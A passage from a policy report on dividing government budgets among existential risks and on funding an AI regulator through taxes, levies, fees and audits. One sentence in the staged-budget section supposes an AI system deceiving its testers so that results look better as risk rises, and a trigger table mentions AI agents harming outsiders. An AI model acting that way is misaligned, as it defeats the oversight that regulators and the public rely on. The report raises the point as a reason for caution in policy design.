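AI's share falls from 100% to 49% to 19% as the budget grows, even though the estimates of each risk stay the same. AI work is cheap in this example, so $4.9 billion a year removes 91% of the AI risk that money can remove, and further money reduces risk more elsewhere. People who agree about every risk can therefore favor different shares for AI because they have different total budgets in mind.

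If the AI risk is ten times lower, the first dollars spent on AI remove only 0.015 points of risk per billion, less than the first dollars spent on either pandemics or nuclear war. The first $3.3 billion therefore goes to those two. AI then gets only $0.8 billion, because just 0.03 points of AI risk can be removed and spending soon exhausts them.

Raising *k* for AI to 20 also cuts the return on the first AI dollars to 0.015, yet AI gets $3.9 billion. Reducing the risk is now expensive, but there are still 0.30 points to remove, so the return falls slowly as spending rises. A budget office that knew only the return on the first dollars could not tell a small AI risk from one that is expensive to reduce, although the right AI budgets for the two cases differ almost fivefold.

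The last row changes what counts as harm. If a government counted only existential catastrophes, the nuclear risk would fall from 0.5% to 0.01% on Ord's estimates, and preventing nuclear war would get no money. That would be a strange result for a government that also wants to prevent billions of deaths, so it should weight each catastrophe by the harm it would do before comparing returns.

### Existing spending and other costs

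Existing spending on a risk lowers the return on new money for that risk. Suppose the $10 billion is new and governments already spend $5 billion a year on pandemics. Pandemics should then get only $1.0 billion of the new money instead of $3.1 billion, while AI gets $5.4 billion and nuclear war $3.5 billion. Private spending has the same effect. If developers already spent $2 billion a year on safety work as useful as the government's, AI would get $3.1 billion of public money instead of $4.9 billion.

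However, the analyst has to check whether the risk estimate accounts for current programmes. A forecaster who puts a risk at 0.3% has probably assumed that they will continue. If so, the estimate already reflects their effects, and adjusting it for existing spending would count those effects twice.

The example also leaves out what regulation costs others. Suppose all the AI money pays for regulation, each public dollar costs companies and their customers another $3, and the $10 billion limit covers both public spending and these private costs. AI's share is then $7.1 billion, of which the regulator gets only $1.8 billion. A legislature that considered only public money would give the regulator $4.9 billion and impose almost $15 billion in costs on companies and their customers.

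The money for AI risk must also be divided among regulation, safety research and defences. If research removes 0.01 points of risk for $60 million and a regulator needs $400 million to do the same, research should get the money first, until removing another 0.01 points through research also costs $400 million. Denkenberger and colleagues' estimates imply the $60 million figure, but the $400 million figure comes from an invented example, so the comparison is only an illustration. It also treats research and regulation as separate, although a regulator needs the tests that researchers invent, and those tests may do little good until a regulator can require companies to use them.

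### Shares in proportion to risk

A simpler approach is to divide the money in proportion to the size of each risk. In the basic example, AI would get $5.6 billion, pandemics $1.7 billion and nuclear war $2.8 billion. This division would remove 0.352 points of risk, almost as much as the 0.355 points from the best division.

This good result is mostly luck. Dividing the total in proportion to risk would still give AI $5.6 billion if *k* were 20, or even if spending could not reduce AI risk at all. This method may be a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about what the money would achieve, but a ministry usually has some information about that.

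### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many philanthropists use a test that does take account of what money achieves. They ask how important a problem is, how tractable it is and how neglected it is. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the careers charity's precise version, in which the good done by an extra dollar is the product of three quantities:

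(good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

Multiplying the parts cancels the repeated terms and leaves the good done per extra dollar. 80,000 Hours scores each part on a scale where two extra points mean a tenfold improvement, so people can add the scores instead of multiplying.

In a hypothetical example, AI carries a 1% risk, the world spends $10 million a year on it, and doubling that spending would remove 1% of the risk. Pandemics carry a 0.3% risk, the world spends $10 billion a year on them, and doubling that spending would remove 10% of the risk. AI scores 26 and pandemics about 21. A direct calculation also favors AI, because another $10 million would remove 0.01 percentage points of AI risk, while it would take $3.3 billion to remove as much pandemic risk. The next dollar is therefore about 330 times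 as useful against AI.

That result is about the next dollar, so the scores can't be used as shares of the billions a finance ministry has to divide. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of resources solves the same amount of the problem. Under that assumption, the marginal return is inversely proportional to total spending, and marginal returns are equal across problems when total spending on each is proportional to its importance multiplied by its tractability. For AI that product is 1% × 1%, and for pandemics it is 0.3% × 10%, three times as much. On these figures, AI spending should rise from $10 million to about $3.3 billion before pandemics get any new money, but pandemics should still have three quarters of the total.

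The scores also depend on how a problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones, so "stopping AI models from helping to design pathogens" could outscore "AI risk", the broader problem that contains it. American spending on AI risk could be $10 million or $290 million depending on what the analyst includes, and the larger figure makes AI look 29 times less neglected. Using the larger figure doesn't distort the score if the analyst also asks what doubling $290 million would achieve. An analyst who takes the spending from one definition and the tractability from another will get a meaningless score.

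The test helps find problems that deserve a closer look. Once a ministry has direct estimates of what the next $100 million would achieve, it has little reason to break those estimates into three parts.

### A package that gives AI 3%

Shulman and Thornley price their ten-year package of measures item by item, which makes it possible to see how they divide the money.

| Item | Cost over ten years | Share |
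|---|---|---|
| Biodefence in the Biden administration's 2023 budget request, extended from five years to ten | $176.4 billion | 55% |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory, to monitor US water for new pathogens | $122.4 billion | 38% |
| Larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion | under 1% |
| Nuclear risk | up to $10 billion | 3% |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion | 3% |

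Shulman and Thornley allocate about $300 billion of the $319.6 billion to biological risks and at most $10 billion to AI. Yet in the figures they use from Ord, AI accounts for 10 of the 18 percentage points of summed risk, or 56%. If they had divided the money in proportion to risk, AI would have received about $178 billion.

The 3% came from listing worthwhile measures and adding up their prices, so it was never meant as the best share. Some measures cost more than others. The observatory would cost $18.4 billion to set up and another $10.4 billion a year to run, whereas AI safety research mostly needs people and computing power. If there are only enough qualified people to use $1 billion a year, another $168 billion would achieve little.

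The biological measures also protect against ordinary pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley think this alone justifies their cost, because the measures would only have to cut the yearly risk of a pandemic as bad as Covid-19 by a fifth, from about 1% to 0.8%. A government that funded the measures for that reason could pay for them separately from the money it divides among existential risks.

That argument covers the biological measures as a group, but a group can be worth its price even if the last $50 billion spent on it is not. Shulman and Thornley also estimate the risk reduction only for the whole package, so we can't tell how much each item contributes or whether moving $10 billion from the observatory to AI would help.

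The package spends about $1 billion a year on AI, $30 billion on biological risks and $1 billion on nuclear war. On the curves in the worked example, the last dollar for AI removes 100 times as much risk as the last dollar for biological risks. Dividing the same money into $7.4 billion for AI, $16.0 billion for biological risks and $8.5 billion for nuclear war would raise the total risk removed from 0.31 to 0.52 points. With the other curves unchanged, $1 billion a year would be enough for AI only if the first $0.3 billion removed nine tenths of all the AI risk that money can remove.

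These invented curves leave out how much spending on biological risks also helps against ordinary pandemics, so they exaggerate the case for moving money away from those risks. Still, AI's share of the package looks more likely to be too low than too high, unless qualified people are very scarce.

The $10 billion would pay for safety research and for devising norms, policies and institutions, but not for inspectors or enforcement. It also leaves out the costs that regulation would impose on developers. The 3% is therefore not an estimate of how much AI regulation should get.

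### Projects that change each other's value

The analysis so far assumes that the value of protection against one risk doesn't depend on what the government does about the others. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this assumption fails for very large projects. Protection against each catastrophe can be worth more than it costs when considered alone, even if the government would be wrong to pay for all of it.

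In the simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date, and each would halve consumption. The government can prevent either one by giving up 35% of consumption both now and at that date. Well-being in each period is −1 divided by consumption, so a given loss hurts more the poorer people are.

| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
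| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Preventing either catastrophe alone is worth up to 40% of consumption and costs 35%, so each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But preventing both is worth only 60%, not 80%. After giving up 40% to prevent the first, people would give up at most a third of what remains to prevent the second. That is less than the 35% it costs, so the best choice is to prevent exactly one.

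Martin and Pindyck turn this into a general rule. Let *w* be the largest share of consumption that people would give up for ever to prevent a catastrophe, and *τ* the share that prevention actually costs. With the same kind of well-being as in the table, the benefit is *B* = 1/(1 − *w*) − 1 and the cost is *K* = 1/(1 − *τ*) − 1. The government should choose the set of projects with the highest value of

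(1 + sum of the *B*s) / (product of the (1 + *K*)s)

The benefits add up while the costs multiply, so each additional project has to pass a harder test than the one before.

Choosing the best project first and then adding the next best can lead to the wrong set of projects. In another of their examples, preventing the first catastrophe is worth half of consumption and costs a third of it. Preventing either of two others is worth three eighths and costs a fifth. Preventing the first is the best single choice, with a score of 1.33, and preventing all three scores 1.37. But preventing only the second and third scores 1.41, so the government should leave out the project it would have picked first. With *N* catastrophes there are 2^*N* combinations to compare, or 128 for seven.

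Martin and Pindyck also try the rule on seven rough cases: a mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. AI is not among them. At the lower of two levels of aversion to large losses, the government should prevent everything except the climate catastrophe and earthquakes. At the higher level, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The climate catastrophe becomes worth preventing because it is unlikely but very severe. Martin and Pindyck call the numbers speculative, and the results are more useful as a warning about method than as advice on what to fund.

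The result has little effect on budgets of the size governments now consider. Martin and Pindyck say the ordinary test works if projects are few enough and small compared with the economy. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about 0.1% of GDP a year and, on their cautious figures, has benefits worth about twice that. The result would matter much more if a government took seriously Jones's figure of 15.8% of GDP for AI and then considered similar sums for pandemics and nuclear war. AI regulation could also become a very large project because of the costs it imposes, for instance if a rule delayed advanced AI across the whole economy.

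A government can divide its money among all the dangers by paying for partial protection against each. Martin and Pindyck extend the model to partial protection and find that every danger gets some money if the cost of each further step starts near zero and rises steeply enough. They can also treat a policy that protects against two dangers as a single project with both benefits, which is a sensible way to handle a rule that stops AI models from helping terrorists make pathogens.

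Their main model is seriously limited here because its catastrophes reduce consumption and can recur, but always leave survivors. Extinction risks also affect each other in the opposite direction, because surviving one is worth more if another is less likely to kill everyone. Jones notes that his model could include the other risks through its discount factor, and that small ones would hardly change the result. On Ord's figures, removing the 3% pandemic risk would make surviving AI only about 3% more valuable.

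### Deciding when the probabilities are in dispute

All these methods require probabilities, and experts' estimates for AI differ by a factor of ten or more. Suppose half of a government's advisers put the decade's AI risk at 1.0% and half put it at 0.1%, but they agree on everything else in the worked example. With $10 billion to divide, the first group would spend $4.9 billion a year on AI and the second would spend $0.8 billion.

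The government could average the two sides' probabilities. If it trusts both sides equally, the average is 0.55% and AI gets $3.8 billion. Averaging the two proposed budgets instead would give AI only $2.8 billion, which is too little, because each dollar spent on AI removes ten times as much risk if the worried advisers are right. Even if the government gave those advisers' view only a 10% chance of being correct, AI should get $1.9 billion, more than double what the sceptics propose.

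Jones's figure of 8.1% of GDP is the average of the best budgets for many different combinations of inputs. But a government must choose one budget before it knows which combination is true, so it needs the budget with the best average result across all the combinations. That budget can differ from the average of the best budgets.

Averaging also has a practical weakness, because the AI budget depends on someone's judgement of how much to trust each adviser. A government that can't agree on that judgement could choose the budget it would regret least. Regret here means the additional risk the government could have removed had it known the truth.

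| AI budget | Regret if AI risk is 1.0% | Regret if AI risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.8 billion | 0.128 points | 0 |
| $3.2 billion | 0.013 points | 0.013 points |
| $3.8 billion | 0.005 points | 0.018 points |
| $4.9 billion | 0 | 0.030 points |

A budget of $3.2 billion has the smallest worst-case regret. In the table's example, wrongly siding with the sceptics causes about four times as much regret as wrongly siding with the worried advisers. This is an argument for spending more on AI than the sceptics want, even for someone who thinks they are probably right. The argument would be weaker if AI regulation imposed large costs on others, because wrongly siding with the worried advisers would then cause more regret.

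With least regret, a government doesn't have to weigh the advisers against each other, but the most extreme opinion it admits has great influence on the budget. Adding one adviser who puts the decade's risk at 10%, roughly the figure Hubinger gives, doubles the least-regret budget to $6.4 billion, and adding a hundred such advisers would have the same effect. The argument would move from how likely each view is to which views are respectable enough to include, and lobbying over that may be even easier. A government should probably use least regret to check an average rather than to set the budget.

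A cruder method is for the government to guarantee each danger a minimum sum and divide the rest by the usual rule. In the $10 billion example, guaranteeing each danger $1 billion a year lowers the total risk removed by only about 0.0001 points, even if the sceptics are right about AI. But with a $4 billion budget and an AI risk of 1.0%, the same guarantee lowers it from 0.26 to 0.22 points.

The best reason for a minimum is that a government can't build expertise quickly. A small permanent team also helps the government find out whether it has underestimated a risk. The minimum for each risk should therefore be the cost of a competent team, which will differ from risk to risk. An equal sum for every risk would give asteroids as much as AI, although Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from asteroids at one in a million over a century. It would also encourage agencies to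 have their own subject declared a separate existential risk.

### Staged budgets and review triggers

A government also doesn't have to settle the dispute immediately. It could start with the $3.8 billion from averaging and state in advance what evidence would raise or lower that amount. In the example, averaging has an expected regret of about 0.011 points over the decade. If new evidence showed after two years who was right, the government could avoid about four fifths of that regret, which would be worth about $59 billion on Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures. Real evidence is rarely so decisive, but even a small fraction of that sum would pay for a lot of forecasting and testing.

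A useful trigger is one that people outside the agency can check and that relates to a particular part of the calculation. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Trigger | What it changes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The median forecast of a fixed expert panel doubles or halves | size of the risk | recalculate every danger's share within three months |
| AI agents seriously harm outsiders without any person intending it | size of the risk | release reserve money for testing and containment |
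| A fifth of the regulator's technical posts stay empty for six months | how fast returns diminish | hold back the next increase and change the pay rules |
| Developers act on fewer than half of serious findings | mitigable share | give the regulator legal powers before more money |
| Imposed costs exceed the forecast by half | total cost | narrow or redesign the rules |
| Models become much more capable for three years, but independent testers find few serious dangers | size of the risk | reduce the budget towards the minimum |

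The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would arguably have met the second trigger, but months later CAISI probably still had its old budget of about $10 million a year. A trigger is of little use if the money has to wait for the next budget. The legislature could instead appropriate a reserve in advance and let officials spend it only when an independent reviewer confirms that the condition has been met.

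The independent reviewer also matters because triggers create incentives to misreport incidents. A regulator that gets more money after every serious incident has a reason to call minor incidents serious, while developers who want a smaller regulator have a reason to hide incidents. If triggers can raise the budget but never lower it, an increase made during a temporary scare will be permanent.

Governments would have to review spending on each risk according to how quickly that risk changes. NASA can reconsider its asteroid search every few years without much risk, because the number of undiscovered asteroids changes slowly. AI budgets probably need review at least once a year, and after any major change in what the systems can do.

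Increasing funding in stages is safe only if warning signs appear before a catastrophe. Some dangers may give none, and an AI system that can deceive its testers could make test results look better even as the risk rises. A government that expects little warning should base its initial funding on its current estimate of the risk, instead of starting with a token sum and waiting for a trigger to increase it.

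## Who should pay for the regulator

A legislature that has chosen a starting budget still has to find the money every year, including years when nothing goes wrong. Taxpayers fund CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. Starting in January 2027, New York will instead bill the companies its AI law covers.

### Risk-makers, beneficiaries and everyone else

One principle is that whoever creates a risk should pay to control it, as pollution law often requires. Under this principle, frontier developers would pay for the AI regulator, because without their models it would have nothing to inspect. But criminals who misuse those models also create part of the risk, and they will not pay a fee.

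Another principle is that those who benefit should pay. Developers benefit from inspection if it makes people trust their products, and customers benefit if it makes the products safer. Both groups can end up paying for a fee on developers, since companies pass some of their costs on in prices.

A regulator that prevents a catastrophe also protects people who have never used AI. It can't withhold that protection from anyone who refuses to pay, which is the usual argument for funding armies out of general taxation.

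These principles suit different parts of a regulator's work. It is fair to charge a company a fee for examining a new model it releases, because the company causes that cost. Taxes are a better way to fund work that no particular company makes necessary, such as inventing better tests or studying foreign AI programmes. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from June, would instead let CAISI recover the cost of all its duties from large frontier developers and from the licensed private bodies that check them. Those duties include assessing foreign competitors' systems, labelling AI-generated content and listing occupations that need more training places, and it is hard to see why AI developers should pay for the last of these.

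### Four sources of money

| Source | Stability of income | Independence | Burden on small firms | Speed of hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | legislators can cut it every year | free of the industry, exposed to politicians | none | waits for the budget |
| User fee for each review | varies with the number of reviews | regulator gains from more applications | heavy unless the law grants waivers | quick once applications arrive |
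| Levy shared among developers | steady if the law fixes the total first | no company pays for a particular decision | light if bills follow revenue | slow at first, then quick |
| Audit that the developer buys | gives the regulator no income | developer chooses its own examiner | heavy, because much of the cost is fixed | auditors can pay market salaries |

Funding an agency from general taxation doesn't guarantee its independence, as the White House showed when it interfered with CAISI's leadership and publications. Transformer reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department also deleted, without explanation, a web page section describing CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. A levy would not have prevented this, because whoever controls an agency can silence it however it is funded.

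Budget disputes can also disrupt a fee-funded regulator if it needs Congress's permission to spend the fees. During the 2025 government shutdown, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could use fees left over from earlier years to review drugs but could not accept new applications that required a fee. The June draft would avoid this by putting CAISI's fees in a separate Treasury account, which the director could use without a further appropriation. That would make hiring easier to plan but weaken one of Congress's controls over the agency.

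A well-funded regulator can still be unable to hire if pay rules hold salaries down. The June draft would let the Commerce Department pay CAISI's technical staff up to the vice president's statutory salary. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes this as pay at "levels above the GS scale", the ordinary federal pay scale. But the draft's provisions on CAISI would expire after three years, which might put off the specialists the higher pay is meant to attract.

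### Regulators that already charge

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget, a little over $900 million a year, from the companies it licenses. In fiscal 2025 it charged a little over $300 an hour to review an application, plus an annual fee of more than $5 million for each operating power reactor. The annual fees from the roughly 94 reactors raise around $500 million. Congress excludes some work from the fees, including certain international activities, on the grounds that licensees don't create the need for it.

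When a reactor closes, the commission saves little on its shared costs, so the remaining reactors have to pay the closed reactor's share. Congress limited the annual reactor fee in 2019 partly for this reason. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to bill, so losing one could sharply raise the others' bills.

Drug companies pay the FDA a fee for each application, which in fiscal 2025 was about $4.3 million for a new drug with clinical data. They also paid about $400,000 that year for each approved product. Fees now cover roughly two thirds of the cost of drug reviews. A small company can get a waiver for its first application. The FDA may collect fees only if Congress also provides a minimum amount of tax money, which stops legislators from using fees to replace public funding entirely.

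The UK Financial Conduct Authority is funded by the firms it regulates and gets no money from general taxation. It sets its yearly budget, about £780 million in 2025/26, and charges more than 40,000 firms fees based on the type and amount of their business. The smallest firms pay a flat minimum. The authority keeps only enough of its fines to cover enforcement costs and passes the rest to the Treasury, so it can't balance its budget by fining more firms.

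The department that will enforce New York's AI law has used a levy before. It began regulating cryptocurrency companies in 2015 but could not bill them for supervision, according to Markets Media's *NY aims to collect supervisory costs from virtual currency firms*. The state budget for fiscal 2023 gave it that power. Banking Dive notes that the department could already charge other financial firms and expected the new money to help it "continue adding top talent". The department proposed billing companies five times a year, based on its total oversight costs. Blockworks' *NY Wants Crypto Startups To Pay 5 Times Per Year for BitLicense* reported that the department did not indicate the amounts.

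### Whether fees make a regulator lenient

A company that pays a regulator may expect something in return. The evidence suggests that this depends more on what the payment buys than on who pays.

In 1992, drug companies agreed to pay the FDA fees in exchange for faster reviews, and the FDA has since negotiated its deadlines with the industry every five years. The US Government Accountability Office found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and withdrawals are so rare that a few cases could change the result.

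Even if the deadlines caused some bad approvals, patients could have gained overall. Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that faster approval saved 140,000 to 310,000 life-years, against at most 56,000 lost through less safe drugs. This is a good defence of the drug programme but less reassuring for AI, because the FDA can withdraw a harmful drug, while a bad decision about an advanced AI model might be impossible to reverse.

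Bank supervision offers weaker evidence. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many American banks, and Agarwal and colleagues found in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. State agencies rely on fees from banks that can switch to a federal charter, which gives the agencies a reason to be lenient. State regulators also worry about the local economy and often have fewer resources, so the difference can't be attributed to fees alone.

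The clearest evidence concerns auditors who are chosen and paid by the companies they inspect. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Auditors reported that 7% of the factories broke the limit for airborne particles, but the researchers' own measurements found that 59% did. The researchers then assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and repeated some of their measurements. In the second year they also rewarded accuracy. Auditors became 80% less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

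The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the central fund and how much from the repeated measurements. It would also be harder to repeat with AI, because a second inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions but may reasonably disagree with the first about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Still, a government could collect the audit fees itself and choose each developer's auditor at little extra public cost.

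Relying on a few payers is a separate danger. The Financial Conduct Authority would lose little income if one average firm left, but an AI regulator might get half its income from one developer. The legislature can reduce that developer's influence by setting the budget in advance, making the payment compulsory whatever the regulator decides, and promising to cover the shortfall if a payer leaves.

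### What the AI laws provide

| Law or proposal | Who pays the public body | Who pays for outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | large frontier developers | the law requires no audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | developers pay a fee when they register | developer |
| EU AI Act | EU and national taxpayers | companies, for some high-risk systems |
| White House accord | creates no public regulator | the companies that signed |
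| June 2026 draft | taxpayers and developers | developer |
| FRONTIER Act | taxpayers, except for registration costs | developer |

New York's amended law gives rulemaking and enforcement powers to the state's Department of Financial Services. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* says a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the costs. These include "all direct and indirect costs" of administering the law, so the levy can pay for much more than keeping a register.

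The clause divides the costs "in pro rata shares" but doesn't specify whether the shares should follow revenue, the number of models or something else. It also sets no maximum. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a large developer. The stronger incentives are the ban on operating without paying and the office's power to collect an amount equal to the unpaid share.

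Illinois relies more on private auditors. SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires annual independent audits from 2028. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's law requires them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Developers must also file a disclosure statement from 2027, and Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, lists a fee with it. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the developer hires the auditor, the auditor can't have any other financial interest in the developer, and the payment can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again the next year has a reason to avoid displeasing it.

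California legislators have proposed two bills that would regulate the people who check AI. SB 813 would have the state approve private bodies to certify developers' safety work, and AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest. Under either bill, the company that commissions an assessment would pay most of the cost.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially harmonized and effectively a national standard. That should limit developers' legal work, but several states could still charge them for regulators' review of much the same documents.

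The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no general fee for supervising frontier developers, so European taxpayers fund the AI Office's oversight of mostly American companies. The EU does charge large online platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income for supervision under its Digital Services Act. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the European Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act. New York could face similar disputes over the meaning of "pro rata".

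The White House accord of September 2026 leaves companies to pay for their own safety teams and outside auditors. Because the accord is voluntary, a signatory can stop paying.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal would fund a smaller share of its regulator through fees than New York does. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to register developers, set minimum requirements for their safety plans, review incident reports and license private verifiers, but the fees would cover only the cost of registration. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists no section that authorises money for the other work. The June draft from which the bill developed would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, plus fees.

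The bill would also override state rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports, and its sponsors name New York's law as one of its targets. If New York could no longer enforce those rules, its levy would have little left to fund. Federal taxpayers would then have to pay for work that developers were about to pay for in New York, or the work might not get done.

Small developers would avoid most of the bill's costs. Only companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to register and hire an auditor each year. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own safety plan, which would reveal little about whether the plan was good. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier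 to judge whether their precautions were adequate.

Verifiers would have to report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so that the developer could not hide a bad report. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check the findings, much as the researchers in Gujarat repeated measurements. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

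Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this kind of system, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than a legislature can rewrite its rules. That is plausible, but verifiers would compete for developers' business, and a developer may prefer the least demanding one. The threat of losing their licence would deter verifiers from lowering their standards only if the government could identify weak ones before a disaster happened. The bill would also protect verifiers from most lawsuits, which removes another reason to be careful. If the government assigned verifiers and paid them from a central fund, the system would keep their expertise without letting developers choose who checks them.

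The bill may change a lot before a vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Obernolte's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal law, and would require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. If the stronger state laws survive, New York's levy probably will too.

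### A $100 million levy

A country could fund a $100 million regulator by charging frontier developers in proportion to their revenue, but the largest AI companies' revenues are uncertain and growing very fast. In August 2026 Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, although reports in August had put it at just over $40 billion. These figures are unaudited and project recent sales over a full year.

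The table divides the $100 million in three ways. The last row adds Alphabet and Meta, using their total 2025 revenues of about $400 billion and $200 billion. It leaves out other developers for simplicity.

| Revenue that counts | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reports for two AI companies | $51.9 million | $48.1 million | – | – |
| The same, with OpenAI at $40 billion | $38.1 million | $61.9 million | – | – |
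| All revenue of four companies | $9.5 million | $8.8 million | $54.4 million | $27.2 million |

In the first row, the levy takes 0.074% of revenue. If OpenAI passed its whole share on to customers, a $20 monthly subscription would cost about 1.5 cents more. Developers could therefore easily afford the regulator, though the burden of complying with its rules could be much larger.

In the second row, Anthropic's bill rises by almost $14 million although its own revenue hasn't changed, because a company's bill also depends on its rivals' accounts. A regulator would therefore need audited figures for the previous year, so the shares would lag behind a fast-changing market.

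Which revenue counts matters even more. If all revenue counts, Alphabet and Meta pay more than four fifths of the levy, largely because they sell advertising. If only AI revenue counts, they have to separate it from their other revenue, and they could assign sales to whichever business reduces their levy. Spending on AI development might be a better basis. It is more closely related to the risk than advertising sales are, and the FRONTIER Act would already require companies to measure it to find out which rules apply to them.

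Equal shares would be simpler but much harder on a small developer. If a company with $500 million in revenue joined OpenAI and Anthropic in paying, it would owe about $370,000 under the proportional levy but $33 million, or almost 7% of its revenue, under equal shares.

The law should also fix the total amount to be raised and then divide it among the companies, as the Financial Conduct Authority does. If the law fixed the rate at 0.074%, the regulator's income would grow with AI sales. If withdrawing a model cut the industry's revenue by a third, the regulator would lose $33 million, which would give it a financial reason to leave the model on sale.

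A levy can't pay for the first year, because the regulator needs staff before it can write the rules and send out bills. The legislature could lend the regulator the money and recover the loan from later levies. The legislature should also keep paying for work that no developer makes necessary, such as general research.

### Sharing the cost among countries

When one country makes AI safer, other countries benefit too, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Suppose an international testing body would cost $100 million a year and be worth $30 million a year to each of ten countries. No country would fund it alone, although together they would gain $300 million. If all ten paid $10 million, each would gain a net $20 million. But a country that refused to pay while the others still funded the body would gain $30 million, and if enough countries reasoned this way, the body would never be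 created.

A large country has less reason to leave AI regulation to others when the regulator is small. The United States need not wait for other countries, because on Shulman and Thornley's figures even a tiny cut in risk would be worth the regulator's budget. Smaller countries are more tempted to leave the work to others, as are countries that hope to attract developers by imposing fewer rules.

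The International Atomic Energy Agency requires its members to contribute. They share the cost of its regular budget, somewhat over €400 million a year, on a scale based mainly on national income. The United States pays about a quarter. A member that falls two years behind loses its vote. Countries without nuclear power stations still pay, because they too benefit when inspectors stop others from building weapons.

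If countries funded a $100 million AI body according to the United Nations scale for 2025 to 2027, the United States would pay $22 million, China about $20 million, Britain about $4 million and the poorest countries as little as $1,000. This is a reasonable way to pay for protection that benefits everyone, but it doesn't account for who creates the risk, so a rich country with no frontier developer could pay more than a poorer one that hosts several.

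A fairer arrangement would split the regulator's $100 million annual budget between developers and governments. If $60 million were spent examining particular developers' models, a levy on those developers could cover it. Governments could share the remaining $40 million, for common tests and incident reports, according to national income. A country that pays 1% under the United Nations scale would then owe $400,000 a year instead of $1 million. Its residents would already contribute to the levy when they bought AI products, so they would pay for the inspections twice if their government were charged for them too.

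Countries that host no frontier developer but help fund the regulator should get benefits in return, including a vote and access to test results. Otherwise they would be paying for a system in which the United States and China decide which risks the rest of the world must accept. The poorest countries could contribute mainly by reporting incidents and refusing to host developers that want to escape inspection elsewhere.

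## Who should pay for the safety measures that regulation requires

OpenAI and Anthropic could fund a $100 million regulator with less than a tenth of a percent of their revenue, but the safety work the regulator requires could cost them much more. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites accounts in which Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. A rule that moved another 5% of that spending to safety would divert about $1.1 billion a year, eleven times the regulator's budget.

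### The payer and the people who bear the cost

A law can make the developer pay, but the developer will try to pass the cost on. Investors bear it if profits fall, and customers bear it if prices rise or the service gets worse. Workers bear some of it if the developer hires fewer people, although a rule that requires safety research would raise the pay of the few people who can do it. Taxpayers contribute too, because a profitable American company can deduct the spending from its profits before paying 21% federal tax on them. If the safety work slows progress, the public also waits longer for any benefits of the technology.

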